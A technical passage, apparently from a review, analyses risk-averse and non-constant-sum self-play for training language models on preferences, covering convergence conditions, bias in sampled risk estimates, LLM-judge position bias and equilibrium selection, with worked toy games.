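Horwitz and colleagues also estimate how much risk aversion the condition allows. For entropic risk with small τ, they put λ̄ at about τ/4 times the square of the largest gap between any two responses' average win rates against the same opponent. That gap is 0.8 in this game, so the formula gives 0.16τ. Direct calculation, with the same opponent and shift as before, gives 0.24τ. The paper's expansion omits a term that depends on the squared winning margins. Including it lowers the condition's upper limit on τ from about 3.1β to about 2.1β.

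The paper's bound for CVaR has a more serious problem. Near an opponent who almost always answers A, λ̄ is at least 0.2 in this game for every α below 1, but the bound implies that λ̄ goes to zero as α approaches 1 and CVaR approaches the ordinary average. C usually wins against such an opponent, so its rare losses to B all fall among its worst outcomes, however mild the risk aversion. B usually loses, so its wins against C all fall outside its worst outcomes if they are rare enough. The condition therefore requires β to be above 0.4 even for players who are almost risk-neutral.

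### Estimating risk from samples

In training, a developer estimates each certainty equivalent from a handful of sampled opponent responses. On average, this overestimates an entropic certainty equivalent, because the calculation takes the logarithm of an average, whereas it would estimate an average win rate without bias.

With a single sample, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the estimated certainty equivalent is the observed score. On average, this equals the mean score, so a risk-averse method that uses one sample is in effect risk-neutral. In the example, A's true certainty equivalent against an equal mixture of A, B and C is 0.291 at τ = 5. The average estimate is 0.500 with one sample and about 0.311 with eight. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m for m samples, and further rounds of training don't remove it.

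Horwitz and colleagues correct this by estimating the bias and subtracting it from each update. For entropic risk, the approximate bias is

Var(q) / (2τ q̄² m),

where q is exp(−τ × score) and q̄ is its mean. The same samples serve to estimate both, so the correction needs no extra comparisons. The algorithm keeps a running average of the bias and updates it faster than the policy, so that the correction keeps up as the policy changes. The paper describes this *two-timescale* method as a game between a leader, the policy, and a follower, the bias estimate. The remaining bias is of order 1/m². In a small simulated game with 15 samples per update, the correction reduced the final squared error by a factor of between 50 and 100.

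According to the paper, the bias for CVaR is exactly zero if training learns the threshold t along with the policy. A footnote adds that estimating t from a finite sample introduces some bias.

Estimation also becomes harder as risk aversion increases. With a fixed dataset of n comparisons, the paper bounds the divergence between the estimated and true equilibrium policies by an amount proportional to 1/n, provided that the eigenvalue condition holds with some margin. For entropic risk, this bound contains a factor of e^(4τ). At τ = 10, the strongest setting in the reported language-model results, that factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the bound gives no practical guarantee.

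### Tests on safety data

The language-model experiments used Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. One model judged which response was better, and another scored how harmful each response was. The trained policies faced eight opponents: the starting model at five temperature settings and three other chat models. A policy won a comparison only if its response was preferred and less harmful.

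The table gives the average win rate (%) on the worst 12.5 per cent of prompts for the strongest risk-averse version (entropic, τ = 10) and its risk-neutral counterpart.

| Prompts | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 27.1 ± 12.3 |
| Preference and safety labels conflict | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 33.8 ± 9.7 |
| Most severe harms | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 57.2 ± 5.7 |
| Mild harms | 53.6 ± 7.1 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |

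The risk-averse policy is ahead in every row, but the error ranges always overlap. Each figure comes from about 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5 per cent is only 12 or 13 prompts. The other risk-averse versions did less well. On the worst quarter of prompts, the paper compares five versions with the risk-neutral method across all four sets. The risk-averse version did worse in 7 of these 20 comparisons, by as much as 4.7 points for extragradient training with τ = 5 on mild harms. The paper nevertheless describes the improvement as consistent.

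The comparison is also confounded by sample size, because the risk-neutral method in these tables sampled one opponent response per update and the main risk-averse versions sampled eight. In the appendix results, using eight samples improves risk-neutral training considerably. On random prompts, where the table shows the largest gain, risk-averse and risk-neutral policies are largely indistinguishable once both use eight samples. The risk-averse policies still have an advantage on the most severe harms, which is better evidence that risk aversion itself helps.

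Even that advantage is indirect, because training made the policies averse to risk from the opponent's response, while the evaluation measured how much their performance varied across prompts. The paper reports no significant loss in ordinary preference win rate, so the loss in the four-response game may not be typical. The risk-averse policies also varied less from one response to the next.

These experiments all compare training objectives, and every preference-trained policy in them came from single-policy self-play. They therefore can't show whether training a separate policy for each player would have led to a different equilibrium, or whether the single policy reached one at all.

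## Players with different attitudes to risk

Horwitz and colleagues suggest setting a player that is pessimistic about uncertainty against an optimistic one. The pessimistic player would then meet risky responses that a copy of itself would rarely produce. But the game is no longer symmetric, and in general no single policy is in equilibrium with itself. Giving the players different KL penalties has the same effect, even if both are risk-neutral. In both cases a developer usually needs a joint method, which trains a separate policy for each player.

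### Why one equation becomes two

Let c₁(a,π) and c₂(a,π) be the certainty equivalents that the two players assign to response a against an opponent using π. In equilibrium,

log π₁(a) = log π_ref(a) + c₁(a,π₂)/β − log Z₁,

log π₂(a) = log π_ref(a) + c₂(a,π₁)/β − log Z₂.

If one policy π solves both equations, subtracting one from the other shows that c₁(a,π) − c₂(a,π) must be the same for every response a. This always holds when the players share a risk measure, because the difference is then zero. If their risk measures differ, π must satisfy this extra condition, even though the first equation alone has usually already determined π.

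Differences in the players' attitudes to risk sometimes have no effect. With only two responses, every translation-invariant risk measure gives the same fixed gap between them, so both players have the same best replies. With more than two responses, if one beats every other by majority and there is no penalty, both players can always give that response. Each then faces a predictable opponent, so their attitudes to risk make no difference. Attitudes matter when the opponent's response is uncertain and some responses are safer than others.

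### One cautious player and one neutral player

In the four-response game from the previous section, responses A, B and C beat each other in a cycle, 90 per cent of the time, and the safe response S wins 45 per cent of the time against each of them. Here the first player has entropic risk with τ = 5, and the second cares only about its average win rate. The results below are again direct calculations, starting with the case without a KL penalty.

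The neutral player never uses S, because an equal mixture of A, B and C wins five percentage points more often than S does, whatever the opponent plays.

The averse player always uses S. Against an opponent who never plays S, it is worth a certain 0.45. A is worth that much only if the opponent plays C, which beats A, less than 16 per cent of the time. In the same way, B is attractive only if A is rare, and C only if B is rare. That rules out every alternative:

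- If the averse player used only one of the three, with or without S, the neutral player would always give the response that beats it.
- If it used two, say A and B, then C and A would have to be rare, so the neutral player would mostly play B. But A does better than B against both A and B, so the neutral player would never choose B.
- If it used all three, then A, B and C would all have to be rare, which is impossible.

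Against an opponent who always plays S, the neutral player wins 55 per cent of the time with A, B or C, so it can mix them equally. It can also mix them unequally, provided that none becomes so rare that the averse player would gain by switching from S. Playing each at least 16 per cent of the time is enough to prevent this. All of these equilibria give the averse player 0.45 and the neutral player 0.55.

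When both players were risk-averse, this pair of policies was one of several equilibria, and either player could be the one using S. When the players' attitudes to risk differ, the symmetric equilibrium disappears and the risk-averse player always uses S.

Neither form of single-policy self-play reaches this outcome. Training one policy for a risk-neutral player gives the equal mixture of A, B and C, and training one for a risk-averse player gives a policy that chooses S 87.6 per cent of the time. The table shows how much each player could gain by switching to another policy if both used the same one, with the risk-averse player's gains measured in certainty equivalents.

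| Policy used by both players | Averse player's gain | Neutral player's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No S (neutral self-play) | 0.159 | 0 |
| S 60% of the time | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| S 87.6% of the time (averse self-play) | 0 | 0.044 |

The first gain is the difference between 0.45 for S and 0.291 for the mixture. The last gain comes from the neutral player dropping S, which raises its win rate from 0.5 to 0.544. The middle row is a compromise, because adding more S would give the neutral player more to gain, and using less would give the averse player more to gain.

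A KL penalty brings the two policies closer together. With a uniform reference policy and A, B and C equally likely, the equilibrium probabilities of S are:

| Penalty β | Averse player | Neutral player |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 24.1% |

At β = 0.1, S is worth 0.05 less than A to the neutral player, so its odds of choosing S over A are e^(−0.05/0.1), or 0.61. Against the neutral player's policy, S is worth 0.140 more than A to the averse player, so its odds of choosing S over A are e^(0.140/0.1), or 4.07. At β = 1, the two policies are so similar that training only one would lose little, mainly because both stay close to the reference.

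The neutral player's policy in this table does not depend on what the averse player does. A developer could therefore train the neutral policy by self-play, freeze it, and then train the averse policy against it, without updating two networks at once. This works because S does 0.05 worse than the average of A, B and C against every opponent. In most games, each player's best policy depends on the other's.

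### Two meanings of "the same risk measure"

Giving both players the same risk measure does not always make the game symmetric. It depends on which score each player applies it to.

Suppose both players use CVaR over the worst half of outcomes. If each applies it to its own win probability, each focuses on the cases where it does worst, and the game is symmetric. But a programmer might instead record only the first player's win probability and have the second player minimise the CVaR of that. The lowest values are the first player's worst outcomes and the second player's best, so the second player would focus on its best cases and be risk-seeking.

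Horwitz and colleagues define the second player's value for a response in two ways. Let R be the risk measure, a the second player's response and b the opponent's response. The value is R(−P(b,a)) in Lemma 1 and −R(P(b,a)) in the appendix on the general two-player game. The two values are equal for a risk-neutral player but not for a risk-averse one. The table gives the second player's values in the four-response game, with entropic risk, τ = 5, and an opponent who plays A, B and C with equal probability.

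| Definition | Value of A | Value of S | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(−P(b,a)) | −0.709 | −0.550 | S |
| −R(P(b,a)) | −0.291 | −0.550 | A |

Adding one to these values converts them to the second player's own win probability, so A is worth 0.291 under Lemma 1 and 0.709 under the appendix's definition. A wins half the time on average against this opponent, so a player who values it at 0.709 is risk-seeking.

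The appendix describes a contest between a risk-averse and a risk-seeking player as a case of *different* risk profiles, but under its definition, two players with the same entropic risk measure are already in that contest. In the four-response game without a penalty, the risk-averse player would again always use S and the risk-seeking player never would. When the appendix later specialises to one policy, it uses Lemma 1 to show that the players respond to changes in the same way, a step that is valid only with the minus sign inside.

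A developer can check an implementation by computing both players' values for every response against the same opponent policy. If the difference between the two players' values is not the same for every response, Theorem 1 does not justify training a single policy.

### Unequal penalties without any risk aversion

Suppose response A beats response B 70 per cent of the time, and both players are risk-neutral with a uniform reference policy. A's win rate is then 0.2 higher than B's whatever the opponent does. If one player has β = 0.1, it gives A with odds of e^(0.2/0.1) = 7.39, or 88 per cent of the time. If the other has β = 0.5, it gives A with odds of e^(0.2/0.5) = 1.49, or 60 per cent of the time, so a single policy can't represent both players.

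Unequal reference policies have the same effect. If both players have β = 0.1 but the second player's reference policy gives A a probability of 20 per cent, the second player's equilibrium probability of A is 65 per cent instead of 88 per cent.

Unequal penalties could easily arise, for example if a developer gives the opponent a weaker penalty so that it can search more widely for responses that beat the main model. This is a milder problem than unequal attitudes to risk because the game can stay constant-sum. If each player's penalty is added to the other's payoff, the payoffs still sum to one, even when β differs. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, by the same reasoning as for equal penalties, but the two players' policies are different.

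### Training both players

The joint method of Horwitz and colleagues works on the two equilibrium equations together. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the players' logits, the method looks for a pair that makes both of these expressions zero, up to a constant that does not affect the policy:

β(θ₁ − θ_ref) − c₁(·,π₂),

β(θ₂ − θ_ref) − c₂(·,π₁).

Up to a factor of β, the stacked pair is what the paper calls the *joint pseudogradient*. Each line describes only how one player should change its own policy, so the pair is not the gradient of any single loss. In the extragradient version, both players look ahead at the same time, and each computes its certainty equivalents against the other's provisional policy.

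Theorem 8 gives a condition for this to converge, which extends the previous section's eigenvalue condition to two policies. Each player now has its own matrix of rates, J₁ or J₂, and the two policies can shift independently, by ξ₁ and ξ₂, with squares that together add up to one. The joint risk-distortion eigenvalue λ̄ is the largest value, over all such shifts and all pairs of policies, of

Σₐ Σ_b ξ₁(a) J₁(a,b) ξ₂(b) + Σₐ Σ_b ξ₂(a) J₂(a,b) ξ₁(b).

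For two risk-neutral players the two sums cancel, because preferences are antisymmetric. In general, Horwitz and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- If λ̄ is zero or negative, risk aversion does no harm to convergence.
- If λ̄ is positive but below β/2, there is one equilibrium, and each update multiplies the error by about 1 − η(β − 2λ̄).
- If λ̄ is above β/2, the guarantee fails and the policies may cycle.

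As with one policy, λ̄ can't actually be negative, because reversing ξ₁ while leaving ξ₂ alone changes the sign of the whole expression.

This condition, like the one-policy condition, is very demanding. In the four-response game with one averse and one neutral player, λ̄ is at least 3.5, so the theorem requires β to be above 7.

If each player uses INPO's update with its own certainty equivalents and η = 1, small deviations from the equilibrium shrink by at least 7 per cent per round at β = 0.1 and by about 2 per cent per round at β = 0.02. At β = 0.02, a single averse policy playing itself moved away from its equilibrium. Training the two players together works better at the same penalty because the averse player now almost always uses S, so the players hardly follow each other around the cycle. This calculation covers only small deviations and does not guarantee convergence from a distant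 starting point.

If the players differ only in their penalties, convergence is easier to guarantee. The two sums cancel as before, and the smaller penalty replaces β.

Using two players requires a second trainable model, which takes more memory and computation. Horwitz and colleagues use LoRA in their experiments, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Two players could share the frozen weights and keep separate added matrices, which typically contain around one per cent as many parameters as the model. That would remove most of the extra memory, but not the extra computation, since both players would still have to generate responses and update their parameters.

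Since the paper's main experiments use only single-policy self-play, the case for training unequal players jointly rests on theory.

### Risk as a private adversary

*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Eric Mazumdar, Kishan Panaganti and Laixi Shi, 2024) introduced a broader solution concept, the *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium*, which applies to general-sum games with any number of players. Each player has its own degree of risk aversion τᵢ and its own precision εᵢ, which plays the role of 1/β when the reference policy is uniform. Players can therefore differ in both risk aversion and penalty strength.

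The theory represents a risk-averse player as someone who imagines an adversary tampering with the opponent's policy. The adversary lowers the player's score but pays for moving away from the opponent's true policy. For entropic risk,

CE_τ = min over p of { average score under p + KL(p‖π_opponent)/τ }.

*Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) describes τᵢ as a measure of how loosely the adversary is constrained, and a larger τ lowers the adversary's penalty for changing the opponent's strategy. In the four-response game, suppose the opponent mixes A, B and C equally. When a risk-averse player with τ = 5 considers answering A, it acts as if the opponent would play C 87 per cent of the time, because C beats A. A risk-neutral player uses the true figure of 33 per cent. So two players with different attitudes to risk respond to the same opponent as if it were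 using different strategies.

According to *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, every finite matrix game has a risk-averse equilibrium. When players also respond imprecisely, an algorithm can find an equilibrium in polynomial time if the risk measures and response rules satisfy certain conditions, which do not depend on the game's payoffs. This result is useful because a preference game whose players differ in their attitudes to risk is generally not constant-sum, and computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is intractable in the worst case. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) extends the approach to two-player games that continue indefinitely. Its learning algorithm provably converges if the players discount future payoffs heavily enough.

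Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that these risk-averse equilibria are also less sensitive to errors in estimated payoffs. In their version of the earlier game, both players score 1 if they agree on the first response and α if they agree on the second. Standard rules for choosing among Nash equilibria switch from one response to the other as α passes 1, so when α is near 1, a tiny measurement error can reverse the result. They prove that the risk-averse equilibrium moves by at most a fixed multiple of the error.

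That proof assumes the equilibrium is unique, but the definition alone does not guarantee this. With α = 1 and a weak enough penalty, risk-neutral players have three equilibria in this game, as an earlier section found at β = 0.2. A little risk aversion shifts these equilibria slightly but removes none of them. The stability result therefore requires enough regularisation or risk aversion to make the equilibrium unique.

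### Risk attached to a response or to a policy

The theory also shows that the failure of single-policy training depends on where a player applies its certainty equivalent. Horwitz and colleagues apply it to each response and then average over the player's own policy. In the entropic example from Gonzales and colleagues, a player averages its payoff over its own policy and then applies the certainty equivalent to the uncertainty about the opponent's action.

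With the second method and no KL penalty, one policy is enough for any two risk-averse players, even if their attitudes to risk differ. Let π* be an equilibrium policy of the ordinary preference game. It wins exactly half the time against every response it can produce. A player who uses π* against π* therefore has an average score of 1/2 whichever response the opponent draws, so there is no risk and the certainty equivalent is 1/2. Any other policy has an average score of at most 1/2 against π*, and a risk-averse player never values an uncertain score above its average, so neither player can gain by switching.

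In the four-response game, one policy is still enough with a KL penalty and a uniform reference. At β = 0.1, for example, both players use S 16.8 per cent of the time. Other penalised games may need two policies, because a regularised equilibrium policy generally does not win exactly half the time against every response it uses. The argument also fails for a risk-seeking player, who would rather gamble on A than accept a guaranteed 1/2.

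A developer who worries about single bad answers, and so values responses one at a time, will generally need different policies for players with different attitudes to risk. A developer who cares about how a model performs over many answers against an unfamiliar rival may need only one policy.

### Evidence from populations with varied attitudes

The closest experiments use competitive games rather than language models. In *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) train agents with different attitudes to risk against each other. They argue that an agent trained only against itself tends to settle into one style of play and does poorly against unfamiliar opponents.

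In their method, an agent with risk level ℓ, between 0 and 1, weights better-than-expected outcomes by ℓ and worse-than-expected outcomes by 1 − ℓ when it learns. The agent is risk-averse when ℓ is below 0.5, risk-neutral at 0.5 and risk-seeking above it. If a score is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, an agent with ℓ = 0.1 would learn a value of 0.209 and one with ℓ = 0.9 a value of 0.791. As ℓ approaches 0 or 1, the learned value approaches the worst or best possible outcome.

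Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent has 25 steps to reach a flag. The agent gains a point for reaching the flag and loses a point for each step in water, and half the time a strong wind pushes it in a random direction. The researchers trained nine agents, with risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9, to show how the risk level changes the agents' routes.

In the full method, the agents compete with each other while training adjusts their risk levels. Jiang and colleagues report performance comparable to or better than that of existing methods in competitive games, and visibly different styles of play. This supports the idea that opponents with other attitudes to risk make useful training partners. It is weaker evidence about equilibria, because the method aims for strong and varied play and does not solve a game with fixed attitudes. The method also keeps a whole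 population of policies, so its results can't show how much of the benefit a developer would get from just two.

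## Scores that do not sum to a constant

Even when each player maximises its average score, the game may not have a constant sum, because many scores that developers train on break the identity P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1. For example, a judge may favour whichever response it reads second, a tie may score zero for both players, or the developer may add a safety rating to the comparison. Some of these changes are harmless, but others remove the symmetric equilibrium or leave it alongside equilibria in which both players score higher on average.

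### How judges break the identity

The identity holds if the judge must pick one of two responses and their order does not affect its choice. Language models used as judges often fail the second condition. Researchers measure this *position bias* by showing a judge the same pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with 1,120 pairs of answers. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3 per cent of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4 per cent with Qwen-3-4B and 76.2 per cent with Llama3-8B. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertisements and lets the judge declare a tie, reports an average error of 31.4 per cent across eight judges and 24.4 per cent for the best one.

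The bias can strongly favour one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts the pairs of article summaries for which a judge's verdict depended on the order. Claude-Haiku-4.5 had 908 such pairs, and picked the second summary in 794 of them and the first in only one. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position in 273 of its 329 pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 pairs, and favoured the second position in 68 and the first in 38.

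More comparisons don't remove a bias that recurs in every comparison, as Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the two responses are about equally good. Self-play is likely to produce many such pairs, since both responses come from the same policy.

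If a win earns 1 and anything else earns 0, ties break the identity because the two win probabilities add up to one minus the probability of a tie. A precaution against position bias can have the same effect. If a developer shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts a win only when the verdicts agree, at least a quarter of comparisons would have no winner at Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's rate of inconsistency.

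Scores can also fail to sum to a constant when a developer uses absolute scores, for example by adding a safety or quality rating to each response's win rate, or by requiring a response to pass a safety test before it can win. These ratings can have order effects too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that a judge's rating depends on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores.

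### Two ways to pay the second player

Let u(a,b) be the score that response a earns against response b, and suppose the first player receives this score. If the second player receives 1 − u(a,b), it gains by lowering the first player's score, and the game stays constant-sum. If it receives its own score, u(b,a), the game stays symmetric. These two payoffs are equal in the ordinary preference game, where u(a,b) + u(b,a) = 1, but they can lead to different equilibria when that equation fails.

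For example, suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time, but B earns a bonus of 0.3 for being safer. If each player receives its own score, B scores 0.1 more than A against either response, so both players always answer B. If the second player is instead rewarded for lowering the first player's score, it gains nothing from B's bonus and always answers A, while the first player still always answers B. This and the other worked games below are direct calculations, not published results.

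In the version where each player receives its own score, one policy is enough even though the total payoff varies. The reason is that each bonus depends only on the response that earns it. More generally, a symmetric game is equivalent to a constant-sum game if

u(a,b) + u(b,a) = u(a,a) + u(b,b)

for every pair of responses. To see why, subtract u(b,b) from the payoff of a player who faces b. The player has no influence over that amount, so its best replies stay the same, and the adjusted payoffs add up to zero. In the example with the safety bonus, both sides of the equation equal 1.3.

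A developer can therefore add a separate rating to each response's win rate and still train one policy, as long as each player receives its own score. Conditions that involve both responses are different. In the safety tests by Horwitz and colleagues, for example, neither response won if the judge preferred one but the other was less harmful. A developer who trained on that score would be in the same position as one who gives both responses zero for a tie.

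### A judge that favours long answers shown first

Suppose a fair judge would prefer a concise answer C to a long answer L 60 per cent of the time. The actual judge adds 15 percentage points to L's chances whenever it reads L first. If it always reads the first player's answer first, that player's win probabilities are:

| First player's answer | Second player answers L | Second player answers C |
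|---|---|---|
| **L** | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| **C** | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The second player receives 1 minus these amounts. Whatever the other does, the first player does five points better with L and the second does ten points better with C. In the only equilibrium, the first player always answers L and the second always answers C.

Suppose a developer trains one policy against its own copy and always shows the judge the trained policy's response first. L scores higher than C in that position, so the policy settles on L. Both playing L is not an equilibrium, because the copy in second place would win 45 per cent of the time with C instead of 35 per cent with L. A fair judge would also prefer C.

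Averaging the two orders makes the game symmetric again. C now beats L with probability ½(0.60 + 0.45) = 0.525, so both players should always answer C, and one policy is enough.

But averaging removes only half of L's bonus, since L still comes first in half of the comparisons. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the averaged scores give C a probability of 56 per cent, compared with 73 per cent under a fair judge. If the bonus were larger than 20 points, L would still win after averaging. Order averaging therefore guarantees that one policy can solve the game, but the game can still differ from the one a fair judge would have produced.

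If every response gained the same number of points from coming first, averaging would recover the fair probabilities exactly. One policy would be enough even without averaging, because a bonus that every response receives doesn't change which response is best.

*DIAL* (2026) builds on a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a term for display order. In the simplest version, coming first changes a response's log-odds of winning by a fixed amount. Averaging over the two orders then preserves the winner but narrows its lead. For example, if a response has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the first position adds 2 to the log-odds, it wins 94.5 per cent of the time in first place and 24.0 per cent in second, for an average of 59 per cent. A narrower lead has much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. A developer who estimates the order term can subtract it and recover the 70 per cent.

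Some self-play methods average the two orders automatically. Online IPO, for example, draws both responses from the same policy and updates the probabilities of both. Each response is equally likely to come first, so the average update is the same as if the orders had been averaged deliberately. Position bias is a greater danger when the opponent is a separate frozen model and the code always puts the trained model's response in the same position.

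### A tie that earns nothing

Next, suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time and the judge calls two identical responses a tie. A win earns 1, a tie or a loss earns 0, and each player receives its own score. A player's average score is then:

| Own answer | Opponent answers A | Opponent answers B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.7 |
| **B** | 0.3 | 0 |

If a tie earned each player half a point, both would always answer A. Because a tie earns nothing here, each player does better by giving the answer the other does not. Let q be the probability that the opponent answers A. Answering A earns 0.7(1 − q) on average and answering B earns 0.3q, and these are equal when q = 0.7. In the symmetric equilibrium, both players answer A 70 per cent of the time. They tie in 58 per cent of comparisons, and each earns 0.21 on average.

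There are also two asymmetric equilibria, in which one player always answers A and the other always answers B. The player who answers A earns 0.7 and the player who answers B earns 0.3, so even the player with the worse response earns more than 0.21.

A weak KL penalty doesn't remove these equilibria. With a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium probabilities of A are:

| Penalty β | Symmetric equilibrium | Asymmetric equilibria, one player and the other |
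|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 100% and 0% |
| 0.1 | 64.2% | 99.9% and 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 61.0% | 89.3% and 27.6% |
| 0.3 | 59.0% | None |

To check the second row, we can start with an opponent who answers A 4.8 per cent of the time. Against that opponent, A is worth 0.652 more than B, so the odds of answering A should be e^(0.652/0.1), or about 680, which is a probability of 99.9 per cent. Against that reply, A is worth 0.299 less than B, so the odds should be e^(−0.299/0.1), or about 0.050, which matches the opponent's 4.8 per cent. After subtracting their own penalties, the players get 0.60 and 0.24, both more than the 0.23 each gets in the symmetric equilibrium.

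The asymmetric equilibria disappear when β exceeds about 0.24. The proof for β above 0.25 is short. When the opponent's probability of A changes by one percentage point, the best reply changes by at most 0.25/β points, which is less than one. The best replies to two different policies are therefore closer together than the policies themselves, so the two policies can't be best replies to each other.

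The higher scores in the asymmetric equilibria don't necessarily make them better for users. If ties earn nothing only because of how someone wrote the scoring code, the second model in an asymmetric equilibrium has learned to give the worse answer every time. The sensible remedy is to give each player half a point for a tie. In this game, any tie score between 0.3 and 0.7 makes A the best answer whatever the opponent does, so the scores don't have to sum to a constant. But if the developer wants a pair of models to offer users two different answers, the penalty for duplicates is deliberate, and a single policy that answers A 70 per cent of the time is a poor substitute because it often gives the same answer twice.

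### Why training one policy does not reveal the others

The one-policy convergence test from the work on risk measures whether a shift in the policy makes itself more attractive. With two responses, the quantity it measures is

λ̄ = ½[u(A,A) + u(B,B) − u(A,B) − u(B,A)].

The test requires λ̄ to be below β/2. Here λ̄ is −0.5, so the game passes for every β, including values at which it has three equilibria. If both players shift towards A, they tie more often and A becomes less valuable, which pushes them back. The test does not cover the case where one player shifts towards A and the other towards B. The joint version does, and it gives λ̄ = 0.5, so it guarantees a single equilibrium only if β is above 1.

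In the earlier game, by contrast, where both players score 1 for choosing the same response, the one-policy quantity is +1 and the test fails unless β is above 2. So the test can detect the risk of several symmetric equilibria, but not asymmetric equilibria.

Evolutionary biologists know the same contrast from the hawk-dove game, another name for Chicken. John Maynard Smith and others used it in the 1970s to explain why animals often hold back in contests over food or territory. Hawks fight for the prize and doves give way. When animals from a single population meet at random, each type does better when it is rarer, so the population returns to a stable mixture of the two.

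The outcome changes if there are two populations, such as owners of territory and intruders, and members of each meet only members of the other. A small surplus of hawks among the owners makes it better for intruders to be doves, which makes it better for owners to be hawks. The mixture is therefore unstable, and one population ends up all hawks and the other all doves.

Single-policy self-play corresponds to the one-population case and a joint method to the two-population case. In the tie game with no penalty, if a single policy trained using multiplicative weights with a step size of 1 starts close to the 70 per cent equilibrium, its distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 21 per cent per round. If two policies trained the same way start close to it, any difference between them grows by about 21 per cent per round. With INPO's update and β = 0.1, the single policy's distance shrinks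 by 33 per cent per round, while the difference between two policies grows by 13 per cent.

A developer who trains one policy therefore sees it converge smoothly, without the cycling that occurs in rock-paper-scissors, and gets no sign that two policies would have separated. Even a method that trains two policies jointly separates them only if they have different starting points or different random samples, because identical learners stay identical in any symmetric game.

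### Does the equilibrium lie off the diagonal?

Horwitz and colleagues claim that when preferences are not constant-sum, the joint equilibrium "genuinely lies off the diagonal", meaning that the two players use different policies. Whether this is true depends on how the second player is scored.

In the appendix containing the claim, the second player gains by lowering the first player's score. With that setup, the claim is correct for the judge who favours long answers. It is also correct for the tie game if the second player receives 1 minus the first player's score. The first player then answers A 30 per cent of the time and the second does so 70 per cent of the time. The first player scores 0.21, and neither can do better by switching.

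There are exceptions even with this payment rule. If the judge's bonus for a long answer in first place is 5 points instead of 15, each player does better with C whatever the other does, so both always answer C even though the preferences still violate the constant-sum identity. Adding a KL penalty makes their policies differ, because C's advantage is 5 points for the first player and 10 for the second. At β = 0.1, the first player answers C 62 per cent of the time and the second 73 per cent.

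If each player receives its own score, the claim is wrong, because every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium. The tie game also has asymmetric equilibria, but it still has a symmetric one.

Horwitz and colleagues add that off-diagonal equilibria are not a problem if a developer trains both players jointly. For risk-neutral players under the payoff rule in their paper, this is correct for any table of scores and any positive β, because the players' effects on each other cancel. Those effects may not cancel when each player receives its own score. At β = 0.1, the tie game has three equilibria, and the paper's theorem doesn't determine which one joint training will reach.

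### What no-regret learning guarantees

In a constant-sum game, if both players use no-regret learning, their average policies approach an equilibrium. In a general-sum game, the guarantee is weaker and applies to the *joint* record of play, which pairs the policies the players used in each round. This record approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over pairs of responses such that neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed response. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices may be correlated.

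The tie game has a coarse correlated equilibrium in which a coin toss decides who answers A and who answers B. Each player earns 0.5 on average. A player who ignored the coin and always answered A would meet B only half the time and earn 0.35, and one who always answered B would earn 0.15.

The result depends on this correlation, which is lost if a developer averages each player's policy separately. Both players would then answer A half the time, independently, and score 0.25 each. Either could raise its score to 0.35 by always answering A. So the standard practice of averaging one player's policies over the run, which works in constant-sum games, can fail here even when both learners have no regret.

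The guarantee also does little to ensure a good outcome. The coin toss, both asymmetric equilibria and the symmetric equilibrium all satisfy it in the tie game. The symmetric equilibrium is the worst coarse correlated equilibrium for both players. However often the opponent answers A, one of the two fixed responses scores at least 0.21, so every coarse correlated equilibrium gives each player at least that much.

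The players' attitude to risk can also decide which equilibrium they reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) gives a symmetric game with four actions and several symmetric equilibria. In this game, sufficiently risk-seeking players end up at the equilibrium with the highest payoff, and sufficiently risk-averse players end up at the one with the best worst-case payoff.

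Recent work has made the convergence much faster. The distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium equals the larger player's regret divided by the number of rounds T. Standard no-regret methods have regret of order √T, so this distance shrinks like 1/√T. Optimistic Hedge, which is the optimistic update described earlier with each player facing its own opponent, does better because it uses each round's scores to predict the next round's. The published bounds on its regret have fallen steadily:

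| Result for Optimistic Hedge | Growth of regret with T |
|---|---|
| Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2015 | T^(1/4) |
| Chen and Peng, 2020 (two players) | T^(1/6) |
| Daskalakis and colleagues, 2021 | log⁴ T |
| Ha, 2026, earlier paper | log T |
| Ha, 2026, later paper | Constant |

Ha (2026) proves the last of these in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. With a small enough constant step size, regret never exceeds a fixed bound, so the distance shrinks like 1/T. The maximum step size and the bound both depend on the numbers of players and actions, but the proof doesn't specify either. Two other algorithms from 2026, ECHO-OFTRL and HOOD, have explicit bounds that don't grow with T, but each update requires solving a smaller problem.

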